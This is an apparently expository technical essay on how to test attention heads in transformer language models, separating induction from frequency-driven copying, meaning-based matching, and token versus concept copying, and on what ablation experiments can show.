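Suppose a sequence contains token A followed by B three times and by C once, with distinct random tokens between the pairs, and then ends with another A. The possible mechanisms predict different amounts of attention from the final A to B. The table gives the total attention weight across all positions where B occurs.

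| Mechanism | C comes last (B, B, B, C) | C comes first (C, B, B, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the most recent match | 0 | 1 |
| Copy from the first match | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all matches | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These values assume that the head puts all its attention on matches. Both orders are necessary because when C comes first, copying from the most recent match is hard to distinguish from strongly preferring the more common continuation. The token before A should be different each time, including at the final A, so that a head that uses a longer context doesn't find a better match at one of the earlier As. B and C should also occur equally often overall, because otherwise a head that copies frequent tokens regardless of what precedes them would also favour B. Placing C twice after other tokens balances the counts.

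A confident prediction is not evidence that the head picked a single match, because a head that attends to continuations in proportion to their counts can also produce one. Suppose two continuations, B and C, have the same learned probability, and their counts give B 0.75 of the attention and C 0.25. If the head's output strength τ is 10, their logits differ by 5, so B is about 148 times as likely as C and gets over 99% of the probability the two share.

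*Rethinking Associative Memory* reports a test of this kind on a trained two-layer transformer. The training data consisted of pairs such as "Tokyo Japan", from a set of analogy questions with 232 different words. Each of the 1,000 test prompts paired a capital with two words it had not been paired with in training. The prompt gave all the repetitions of the first pair, then all the repetitions of the second, and ended with the capital alone.

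As the first pair became more common, the model chose its continuation more often. The model's preference switched when the two counts were nearly equal. If the model had simply copied from the most recent match, it would have chosen the second continuation throughout. The result supports counting, but it doesn't show that the model counted only what followed the capital, because the more common continuation was also the more common word in the prompt.

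Sometimes the model gave an answer from its training instead. This happened more often when the counts were equal, as the formula predicts, because each continuation then gets only half of the support from the context. But it also happened more often when one continuation made up nearly all the examples. The formula predicts that it should happen less often in that case, because the support for that continuation is at its highest.

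Position can also affect the result if the previous-token head is imprecise. In a weaker version of the hand-set model, that head spreads some of its attention over other earlier tokens. If two continuations occur once each, at positions $t_1$ and $t_2$, and neither pair occurred in training, the later one wins only if

$$e\,(t_2 - t_1) < t_1 + e - 1$$

where *e* is Euler's number. With the first continuation at position 10, the second wins up to position 14. With the first at position 100, the second wins up to position 137. An apparent preference for early or recent matches can therefore come from the earlier layer, so a conflicting-continuation test should vary the distances as well as the order.

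### Contexts that agree only in part

Conflicting continuations show whether a head averages over matches, but not how many preceding tokens it compares. For that, one can use a sequence with three related phrases, separated by unrelated tokens:

"seven blue run … cup blue if … seven salt door … seven blue"

The sequence ends in "seven blue". Earlier in the sequence, "run" follows a pair that matches both words, "if" follows a pair that matches only "blue", and "door" follows a pair that matches only "seven". The table gives each candidate's score before the softmax, relative to a position with no match.

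| Candidate | Head that compares only the current token | Head that adds up partial matches | Head that requires both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ | S |
| if | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_1$ | 0 |
| door | 0 | $\beta_2$ | 0 |

The first two columns are predictions from the scoring rule of D'Angelo and colleagues, with $\beta_2 = 0$ in the first column. S is the score of a complete match for a head that ignores partial matches.

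In a head that adds up partial matches, the difference between the scores of "run" and "if" should equal the score of "door", since both are $\beta_2$. If "run" scores much higher than "if" and "door" together, the head responds to the combination, not just the separate tokens. For example, scores of 4 for "run", 3 for "if" and 1 for "door" would fit the additive rule with $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, whereas scores of 4, 0 and 0 would mean the head needs both tokens.

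Scores are better than attention weights here because the weights also depend on the number of other positions. The roles of the words and the order of the phrases should vary across many sequences. Otherwise differences between particular tokens, or a preference for recent text, could look like differences between types of match.

### Rival or generalisation

Counting in the context is best understood as a generalisation of induction. The head still compares tokens to find earlier occurrences, attends to the tokens that followed them, and raises their probability. This meets both parts of Olsson and colleagues' definition, and their wording of prefix matching allows for several recent tokens. With one exact match and a large β, the head behaves exactly like the textbook induction head.

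The standard circuit already averages over earlier continuations of the current token, because a shifted-key head gives them all the same match score. To copy only from the most recent match, the head would also need a preference for recent text. The task that Sanford and colleagues used in their proof requires the most recent match, which the standard circuit doesn't single out by default.

The description stops being useful when β is close to zero, because the head has the same formula but no longer matches context, and its predictions are those of frequency-driven copying. Partial matches are a less obvious problem. If the head attends to "door" because "seven" occurred two positions earlier, even though "door" did not follow "blue", it fails the strict definition of prefix matching. The same head would meet that definition whenever a full match was available. Estimates of $\beta_1$ and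 $\beta_2$ are therefore more informative than the label "induction head" alone. Small transformers also tend to learn estimates from shorter contexts before longer ones, so the same head may fit different descriptions during training.

Learned n-grams are a separate mechanism, because they depend on which words usually occur together rather than on what followed the current word earlier in the text. Real heads could combine the two. In the small model with 11 multigram heads, one of the two induction heads mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. That head still looks up earlier text, but its usefulness evidently depends on which tokens it finds.

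The Markov-chain experiments also limit what "partial match" can mean. Renaming the five tokens would not change those tasks, so no two tokens are more alike than any other two. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that if a simplified transformer starts training with the same symmetry, and its first layer copies tokens, its matching head can only test whether two tokens are identical. Natural language does not have this symmetry. "Cup" is closer in meaning to "mug" than to "seven", and a head trained on ordinary text could also learn to give partial credit for such similarity.

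## Testing for matches on meaning instead of identical tokens

A head matches on meaning if it completes the sequence A\*, B\*, …, A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. If "cup seven blue run if" is followed by "mug eight azure", such a head attends from "azure" to "run" and may raise the logit of "run" or of a related word such as "sprint". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that such circuits account for most of the in-context learning in large models.

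Meaning can affect both the QK and OV circuits of a head. The QK circuit determines whether "azure" is close enough to "blue" to count as a match, and the OV circuit determines whether the head writes the exact token "run" or something more general. A head can use meaning in one circuit and exact tokens in the other, and several of the studies below test only one circuit.

### How the standard circuit can match on meaning

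The standard circuit needs no extra parts to match on meaning. Its score depends on how well the current token agrees with the token before the key position, and the formula doesn't require the two to be identical. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a meaning part $m(t)$, which related words share, and an identity part $u(t)$, which is unique to the token. If the circuit keeps the two parts separate, the matching term becomes

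$$\text{score}_{ij} = a\; m(t_i)\cdot m(t_{j-1}) \;+\; b\; u(t_i)\cdot u(t_{j-1})$$

where *a* and *b* are the strengths with which the circuit responds to each part. Take one head that gets all 6 points of an exact match from identity, and another that gets 4 from meaning and 2 from identity. With 50 other keys that score 0, their attention to "run" would be as follows.

| Current token | Head that matches identity | Head that also matches meaning |
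|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| azure | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| salt | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In a large model, an induction head reads vectors that earlier layers have processed, which may represent an English word and its French translation in a similar way. Olsson and colleagues suggest that one head could copy literally when it reads the tokens directly and match more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added. They could not check this in the weights of their large models.

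### Three heads that pass the random-token test

Olsson and colleagues drew their evidence from three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They scored each head on random tokens, then examined its behavior on more meaningful text.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

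Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on one sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the words in the earlier versions whose meaning came next. Its attention formed a rough, uneven diagonal because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation. The researchers guess that later layers have to process its output first, which would fit its low copying score.

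The test for the pattern-matching head used lines that each contained two words, a colon and a label. A month and an animal got the label 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. To predict the label, the model had to find an earlier line of the same type. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions.

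If the four types are equally common, a head that matched only the colon would give the correct positions about 25% of its attention. A head that looked for the same animal or fruit word would reach about 50%, because "lion" is as likely to follow a colour as a month. Lines that repeat both words exactly would raise these figures, so the 65% alone is not decisive. Better evidence is that on the line "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which shares no word with it, and not to "grey bird", which also contains "bird".

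Another difference is that a translation head has to write a different token from the one it attends to, while a pattern-matching head can match loosely and then copy the label exactly.

The location of the pattern-matching head is uncertain. It is in layer 8 according to the table of scores but in layer 26 according to the text, and the web version of the paper contains both numbers. The head's reported location is therefore not evidence about whether abstract matching happens early or late in the model.

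All three heads satisfy the behavioural definition of an induction head. The pattern-matching head has a higher prefix-matching score than the literal one, so a high score does not mean that a head requires identical tokens. But Olsson and colleagues chose these three examples and do not report how common such heads are.

A low induction score doesn't rule out matching on meaning either. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry an opinion from the prompt into the model's answer. It counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching and copying scores were both in the top 5%. Seven of the 1,024 heads qualified, but none of the ten strongest opinion heads did. This is good evidence that the opinion heads are not ordinary induction heads. However, both scores were measured on exact repetitions of random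 tokens, so they can't show whether a head responds to similar meanings.

### Similar names for different mechanisms

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic induction head" for a head that attends to one word and raises the logit of a second word related to it. For example, such a head attends to "pen" and makes "writing" more likely. This is the best-known use of the term, although it sounds like a name for a head that matches on meaning.

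"Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning" tested InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads, on 1,000 paragraphs with labelled relations between words. A head counted for a pair only if it attended to the first word more than 2.2 times as much as to any other word. Its score was the share of its total boost to earlier words that went to the second word. For subjects and objects of verbs, this share came close to 0.3 in the strongest heads. It stayed below 0.1 when an arbitrary word, the tenth token of the text, replaced the second word.

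They also studied seven relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for", after replacing the entities with single letters. A head therefore couldn't rely on associations between the original names. Each relation involved between 5 and 15 heads.

These heads satisfy neither part of the definition of induction. The current word doesn't have to resemble anything earlier in the text, and the heads raise the logit of a word other than the one they attend to. They could help a model output a related word, but they would not by themselves produce an induction stripe.

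*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that are closer to induction. The researchers gave Llama3-70B two examples of a rule such as ABA, in which the third token repeats the first, followed by an incomplete third example. The tokens were random, and no two examples in a prompt shared any. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time, although neither the identity of the tokens nor their meaning could help.

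Yang and colleagues swapped head outputs between prompts in which the same token had different roles in the rule. They found early heads that represent a token's role, then "symbolic induction heads" that predict the next role from the earlier examples, and later heads that find the token with that role. The symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of each example, and Yang and colleagues report that they are distinct from standard induction heads. A head can therefore match on structure even when the words are unrelated.

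### Token and concept induction heads

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* provides the most direct evidence for separate kinds of copying. It uses multi-token words to distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

Take "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The procedure was as follows.

1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add "w".
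2. Make a second prompt with a different first half, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Take one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the first prompt and insert it at the same position in the second.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" one position later.

A head that raises "ax" must carry information about more than the next token. The head's concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and phrases. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the increase for the next token.

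When the second token was random, the largest effect of any head was at least three times smaller than with real words, which suggests that the heads with the highest concept scores don't simply copy lists of tokens. But the individual effects are tiny. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next strongest head.

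The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", is about to be repeated, token heads attend to "window" in the earlier occurrence and concept heads attend to "ane". In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and concept copying scores correlated with attention to the last token of the word (0.44).

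This affects where the stripe appears. Just before a word of *m* tokens, the last token of its earlier copy is at lag P − *m*. With a period of 50 and a three-token word, a concept head would attend at lag 47, while the standard score measures attention at lag 49. In a text made of multi-token words, a concept head could therefore show a broken stripe at lags shorter than the induction lag and get a low prefix-matching score.

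To find out what the heads contribute, the study replaced their outputs with averages from unrelated text. The models had to complete a numbered list of ten words that corresponded to an earlier list.

| Task in Llama-2-7b | Without the top concept heads | Without the top token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy collapses |
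| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model can still copy ordinary English words after either change because either route works for them. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, for example writing "comments on his lines" instead of "comments to his lines". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression.

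A further experiment inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. If the correct answer to the first prompt was the Italian word for "child", the model gave the Chinese word for "child". The concept heads had evidently supplied the meaning but not the language. With some pairs of languages, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, supplied the output language but not the meaning. When the study transferred their outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English.

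These results are stronger evidence for copying meaning than for matching on it. In the prompts that identified the concept heads, the token just before the word was the same both times, so a literal match was enough to find the right place. A literal match also works in the numbered lists. At "3." in the English list, a head can attend to the French word after the earlier "3." without recognising any meaning, and the translation happens afterwards.

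*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same distinction to pronouns. It treats recalling which pronoun belongs to an occupation as concept copying, and repeating the most recent pronoun as token copying. It uses separate datasets to identify the heads for each, and reports locating a concept-copying route in particular heads. Here too, the emphasis is on what the heads retrieve.

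### Surface form in repeated disjunctions

Reordering words without changing the meaning is a better test of the matching step. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studies sentences in which a repeated option makes sense because it belongs to a different situation. In one item, a man will move to France or Germany early in life, or to Italy or France later. The next sentence lists "France or Germany or Italy or", and the natural completion is "France" again.

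One test measured how strongly nine induction heads in Llama-2-7b attended from the final "or" to the countries in the first sentence. The heads attended strongly to the second "France" when the first sentence contained "Italy or France", but much less when it contained "France or Italy", which means the same thing. They did not attend strongly to the second "France" in a control sentence that simply listed the countries and mentioned France twice. By contrast, word order had no significant effect on the completions people wrote.

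These heads therefore seem to depend on the surface form. The word "or" occurs several times in the first sentence, so the heads must use something besides the current token to choose the right one. The preceding "Italy" would be enough. Boguraev and colleagues argue that the heads respond to the meaning the context gives each "France", and they show in a separate experiment that the model stores such information. But the control sentence also lacks the phrase "Italy or France", so a purely literal match could explain the attention in both cases.

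The result may not apply to induction heads in general. Boguraev and colleagues took these nine heads from the dual-route work, where they were chosen for their importance in repeating sentences, a criterion that favours literal copying. Reversing the phrase also moves "France" by two positions, so the comparison doesn't control for position.

### The substitution test

To test the matching step with positions held fixed, one can keep the first copy of a block and replace the words in the second. In the running example, the target is always "run" at position 4 and the query is always at position 8.

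| Second copy up to position 8 | Exact matching | Matching on meaning | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup seven blue | High | High | High |
| mug eight azure (related) | Low | High | High |
| taza siete azul (Spanish) | Low | High, if the model represents both languages similarly | High |
| salt lamp river (unrelated) | Low | Low | High |

The entries are predictions for the attention from position 8 to position 4. The unrelated words are essential because, without them, a fixed-offset head would appear to match on meaning. A head that matches on structure, like the symbolic heads in Llama3-70B, might also keep attending to "run" after unrelated words. Reordering segments would then help to distinguish matching on structure from matching on meaning.

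Scores before the softmax allow a more precise comparison than attention weights. If $s$ is the average score at the target, one can calculate

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{related}} - s_{\text{unrelated}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A *g* of 0 means that related words score no higher than unrelated ones, and a *g* of 1 means that related words score as high as identical ones. The second head in the earlier example has scores of 6, 4 and 0 for identical, related and unrelated words, so its *g* is 4/6, or about 0.67. A positional term that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. For a fixed-offset head, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless, so one should check the denominator first.

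The choice of words matters in several ways:

- **Length.** Each substitute should have as many tokens as the word it replaces, or every later position shifts.
- **Spelling.** Spanish "azul" is a better substitute for "blue" than French "bleu", because a head could match "bleu" by its letters.
- **Frequency.** Each substitute should also serve as an unrelated word in other sequences. "Azure" can stand in for "blue" in one and for "cup" in another, which removes any effect of "azure" itself.
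- **Context.** One should replace every word in the second copy. If "seven" stays, a head that compares several recent tokens still has a partial literal match.

A head's output has to be measured separately from its attention pattern. After "azul", a head might attend to "run" and write something that later layers turn into a Spanish verb. The head's direct effect on the logit of "run" could then be small even though the match succeeded.

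If a head attends strongly to tokens after related words but not after unrelated ones, that is good evidence that it matches on meaning. Weak attention after related words is harder to interpret, because a word in a random list may not have a clear meaning. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, and a model might need a sentence to represent it as either. Repeating the test with translated sentences would provide that context, but attention can then also depend on which words are plausible next.

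### One algorithm or separate routes

Olsson and colleagues suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a single general algorithm; for example, translating English into English is the same as copying it. This would explain why their translation and pattern-matching heads pass the standard random-token test, which would then test only the simplest case. They also suggest that a head copies literally or abstractly depending on whether earlier layers have processed what it reads, and they do not choose between the two explanations.

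The ablations in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* fit better with separate routes than with a shared one. If the same heads handled both random-token copying and translation, removing them should damage both. In Llama-2-7b, removing each group of heads mostly affected only one of the two tasks. Concept and token copying scores were also uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models.

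Little overlap between the top heads would be weaker evidence, because two lists of top heads can be almost entirely different even when the heads on them behave similarly. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models. They found no overlap in seven models and only 5% to 15% in the others. Yet in most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

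Token and concept heads are not completely separate. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score and also attends to the ends of words. Removing the concept heads damaged translation less when the words were single tokens, which suggests that token heads can help with meaning. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed random-token copying, and in Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads harmed translation. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and the study suggests that its token and concept routes may still be partly fused.

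The Llama models are therefore better described as having separate routes that share some heads. The routes could still use a common algorithm, because two heads can perform the same lookup on different features, one reading token identity and the other meaning. The ablations show which heads a task depends on but not how those heads find their target. Measuring *g* for the top token heads and the top concept heads would test this directly. If the concept heads had a *g* near 0, they would match literally and differ from token heads only in what they copy.

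## Testing for copying driven by token frequency

Frequency-driven copying does not require a head to match the current token to an earlier occurrence. A head that attends to earlier tokens in the same way regardless of the current token, and copies the tokens it attends to, raises the logit of every token that has occurred so far, and usually raises the most frequent ones most.

### Vertical bands instead of a diagonal

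Such a head needs queries that are nearly the same for every token, so that its score depends only on the token at the key position. Write $w(t)$ for the exponential of that score for token *t*, and $n_t$ for the number of times *t* has occurred so far. The total attention on all occurrences of *t* is

$$\frac{n_t\, w(t)}{\sum_{t'} n_{t'}\, w(t')}$$

If $w$ is the same for every token, the head attends evenly, and each word gets attention in proportion to its frequency in the context. The weights on a word's occurrences add up, so no component has to count them. If full attention to a token would add 10 to its logit, an evenly attending head at the second "blue" in the running example adds 1.25 to "run" and 2.5 each to "cup", "seven" and "blue".

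If the head attends more to some tokens than to others, the attention pattern has vertical bands. In the table, $w$ is 4 for "seven" and 1 for every other word. The induction targets are in bold.

| Query | Key 2 (seven) | Key 3 (blue) | Key 4 (run) | Key 5 (if) | Key 6 (cup) | Key 7 (seven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (cup) | **0.44** | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | – |
| 7 (seven) | 0.31 | **0.08** | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
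| 8 (blue) | 0.29 | 0.07 | **0.07** | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 9 (run) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.07** | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 10 (if) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | **0.06** | 0.25 |

The columns for "seven" stand out in every row, unlike the diagonal. The bold cells average 0.14, compared with 0.13 for a head that attends evenly.

### When it still passes for induction

In text with few distinct tokens, even unfocused attention often falls on an induction target. If a model keeps repeating a three-token phrase, about a third of the earlier positions hold a token that has previously followed the current one. A head that attends evenly would put about 0.33 of its attention on those positions, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.3.

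Averaging can also hide the shape of the pattern. With a block of 50 random tokens, a head that always attends to position 10 has a prefix-matching score of 1/50, or 0.02, because position 10 is the induction target once. That is above the 0.014 for uniform attention. A faint stripe with a weight of 0.02 in every row would have the same score. The two patterns differ when attention is averaged separately at each lag. The head fixed on position 10 gives 0.02 at every lag from 41 to 90, while the stripe appears only at lag 49.

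The model's output is the least informative measurement. A model that guesses evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. If it guesses evenly among the 50 words in the block, its loss falls to ln 50, or 3.9. It could therefore remove almost two thirds of its loss without using word order, while still being right only 2% of the time.

Even accurate copying doesn't show which component copied the tokens. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a built-in copying module and few induction heads copied random sequences better than ordinary models.

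In natural prose, induction and frequency-driven copying often predict the same word. Olsson and colleagues describe a passage in which "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Models that had formed induction heads wrongly predicted the start of "Dursley" the third time, as induction would. But by then the passage has mentioned the Dursleys five times and the Potters once, so copying based on frequency alone would favour the same mistake.

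### Why copying alone is weak evidence

Olsson and colleagues thought basic copying heads were the only other plausible source of in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models, but a poor candidate, partly because one-layer models also have copying heads yet lack the large improvement in in-context learning. Copying is still relevant, because heads in their models with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score too.

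In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) measured prefix matching and copying in OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 attention heads (64 layers of 72). They measured prefix matching on 100 random sequences of 25 to 223 distinct tokens, each repeated four times, and copying on unrepeated sequences of 100 to 892 tokens.

A small set of heads had high prefix-matching scores, all in layer 31 or above. More heads had high copying scores, most of them in layer 41 or above. Bansal and colleagues present the scores as heatmaps and don't count the heads. They conclude that only a small set of heads could do both prefix matching and copying.

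They then ranked the heads by importance for 14 language tasks, which they estimated from how sensitive the model's loss was to each head's output. Removing up to about 70% of the heads, least important first, had little effect on average accuracy. At each stage, they added up the remaining heads' prefix-matching scores and, separately, their copying scores.

| Least important heads removed | Total prefix matching | Total copying |
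|---|---|---|
| First 20% | Much of it remains | Already falling rapidly |
| Beyond 40% | Falls sharply | Continues to fall |

Heads that matter little for these tasks therefore do little prefix matching but can still copy to some extent. This is a correlation, and Bansal and colleagues do not claim that becoming an induction head makes a head useful for them.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* bases its case for using prefix matching alone on this experiment, but describes it as removing heads in ascending order of their copying scores. If that were so, an almost linear decline would mean that nearly all heads copy about equally well. Bansal and colleagues actually removed heads in order of task importance, so the decline is much weaker evidence for that conclusion. If only one head in ten could copy, and those heads were scattered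 evenly through the ranking, removing each tenth of the heads would still remove a tenth of the copying. The heatmap also counts against copying being spread evenly across the model, since most high copying scores are in the top 24 layers.

The recommendation still works against frequency-driven copying, because a head that makes vertical bands gets a low prefix-matching score on a long random block. It works less well against copy suppression heads. Ferrando and colleagues describe heads of this kind in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of a token they attend to if the model is already confidently predicting it. On a repeated block, the model confidently predicts the induction target, so a copy suppression head should attend to that target and produce an induction stripe while making the token *less* likely. The head would pass as an induction head on its prefix-matching score but fail on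 its copying score.

### How common a token was in training

Frequency can also mean how often a token occurred in the training data. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the induction rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", and inferred that it can work on text unlike anything in training.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this claim. Their prompts contained a random pattern, a target token, random filler, and the pattern again, and the model had to produce the target. In Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, every model with at least 410 million parameters was right at least 98.6% of the time when the pattern and filler had ten common words each. Memorised sequences can't explain this result, because the word order was random.

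They then built the patterns from rarer tokens, using each token's index in the vocabulary as a proxy for its training frequency. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging the most common character sequences first, so a higher index usually means a rarer token. Accuracy fell as the index rose, with correlations of about −0.70 to −0.76 for the models with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens was similar across model sizes and did not disappear with more training.

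A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how much. The index is also an imperfect measure of frequency. Niu and colleagues note that developers often build tokenizers from different data than the model's training set. The common tokens Niu and colleagues used were also full words, while a range of indices can include word fragments and other unusual tokens.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) controlled for more of these differences. They counted tokens in Pythia's actual training data and used only lowercase whole words, with the same distribution of word lengths in each frequency band. This left four bands of 703 words, each covering about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies.

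For each frequency band, Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five Pythia models for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to do the copying. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with copying in the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

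This negative result is fairly convincing because the same method detected a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules. However, the method compares connections between whole components, so it could miss differences inside a head. The main comparison also left out the rarest band, where only 97 suitable words remained.

The choice of words may matter for reasons other than frequency. Pythia-160M scored 45% to 60% on Niu and colleagues' copying tests but at least 92.9% in the 2026 study. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the studies may have used different versions of the model.

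Together, these results count against the claim that induction *succeeds* equally well for any token, but they don't show that the lookup itself changes. As in the "Associated Press" example, learned statistics can outweigh a working induction head, and this is more likely when the target is rare. Suppose the strongest competing word has a learned probability of 1%, and the induction head adds 8 to the target's logit. By the formula for combining learned and contextual evidence, this is enough for a target with a learned probability of 1 in 10,000, which needs 4.6 to overtake the competing word, but not for one with a probability of 1 in 10 million, which needs 11.5.

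Olsson and colleagues also qualify their claim in a footnote, where they write that induction heads "largely" separate A from B and that some may specialise in certain kinds of token.

### Shuffling the first block

Shuffling the first copy of a block keeps every word's frequency the same but changes which word follows which. The running example might become "run cup if blue seven cup seven blue". By the final "blue", each word has occurred as often as in the original, but "seven" now follows the earlier "blue".

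| Mechanism | Favours in the original | Favours after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | run | seven |
| Frequency-driven copying with even attention | cup, seven and blue equally | cup, seven and blue equally |
| Fixed offset of 4 | run | blue |
| Learned association between "blue" and "run" | run | run |

These are predictions from the mechanisms, since no published study appears to have run this exact test. Frequency-driven copying and a learned association both predict an unchanged logit for "run", but the attention pattern can distinguish them.

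A random shuffle leaves about one original pair of neighbours intact on average, whatever the length of the block, so it is better to reject any order that preserves a pair. A model that only guesses among the words in the block would keep its loss of 3.9 on the second copy after the shuffle, whereas induction would favour the wrong words.

The closest published experiment is the control that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to find their circuits. Their prompts contain five words, the target, ten other words, and then the first five again. The control replaces the repeated five with random words. The target still occurs once and at the same distance from the end, so neither its frequency nor a fixed offset would explain a difference in how the model treats it. With the selected circuits ablated in this way, accuracy was 0%, so the copying depended on the repeated words.

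The original prompts are also evidence against frequency-driven copying. The target has occurred once, while the five repeated words have each occurred twice. A model that relied on frequency would choose one of those five, yet the four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time.

### A competitor that occurs five times

A stricter test sets one matched word against a more frequent word that has never followed the current one:

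"blue run cup salt seven salt if salt mug salt lamp salt door blue"

At the final "blue", induction favours "run", which has occurred once. Frequency-driven copying favours "salt", which has occurred five times, each after a different word. If a match adds β points to a position's score and all other positions score 0, the attention is as follows.

| β | Attention to "run" | Total attention to "salt" |
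|---|---|---|
| 0 (no matching) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

"Run" gets more attention than "salt" only if β is above ln 5, or about 1.6. We can therefore estimate how strongly the head matches by changing how many times "salt" occurs. If the two words get equal attention when "salt" occurs *c* times, then β is ln *c*. This assumes that the head has no other preference for either word. Here every "salt" is more recent than "run", so a preference for recent tokens would bias the estimate. As with conflicting continuations, the words' roles and positions should vary across sequences.

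A head that uses several preceding words may fail this test even though it performs induction. Niu and colleagues put different random tokens into the two copies of a pattern, leaving only one matching word directly before the target. For patterns of ten tokens, Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% without the extra tokens to 84.4% with five and 70.7% with ten. One matching word was often enough, but longer matches were more reliable. If "salt" wins, one should repeat the test with two or three matching words before concluding that the head copies by frequency.

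### Repeating the measurement in frequency bands

To find out why rare tokens are harder, one can measure the head and the model's accuracy separately in each band of training frequency.

| What falls for rare tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score at the induction target, before the softmax | The head matches rare tokens less well |
| The head's effect on the target's logit, with attention unchanged | The head copies rare tokens less well |
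| Only the model's accuracy | Other components favour more common tokens |

If token frequency alone drives copying, however, attention should not favour the induction target in any frequency band, although the head may still copy some words more strongly than others.

In some sequences, the matched word and the target should also come from different frequency bands. If accuracy falls when the matched word is rare but the target is common, matching is probably the problem. If it falls when only the target is rare, the cause is more likely copying or competition from common words. Niu and colleagues drew the pattern and the target from the same range of indices, so their result doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

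## Removing heads and replacing attention patterns

Most of the tests described so far change the text and leave the model unchanged. They show what a head responds to, but a head can respond to repetition without the rest of the model using its output. Researchers test whether the model depends on a head by removing the head's output or overwriting its attention pattern, and comparing the model's predictions before and after.

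### Five interventions

The table lists the interventions from the least to the most precise.

| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Set the head's output to zero | Does the model depend on this output in any way? |
| Substitute the head's average output | Does it matter that the output varies with the text? |
| Set the output to zero but hold later attention patterns fixed | How much does the head contribute other than by changing where later heads attend? |
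| Block only the attention to the induction targets | Does the head's contribution depend on attending to those tokens? |
| Replace the whole pattern with an idealised one | Is a simple attention rule enough to do the head's work? |

Zeroing a head's output can increase the loss for reasons unrelated to induction. If the head adds nearly the same vector on every text, later layers may depend on that vector, and removing it increases the loss. Replacing the output with its average keeps the vector, but the choice of texts then affects the result, because the average also keeps the effects of whatever those texts have in common.

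Some studies use "mean ablation" for a different intervention. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head attend evenly to all available positions. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) replaces a head's pre-softmax scores with their mean, which has the same effect if the mean is one number for all positions. In both cases the OV circuit still copies, so an induction head would copy tokens according to how often they appear in the context.

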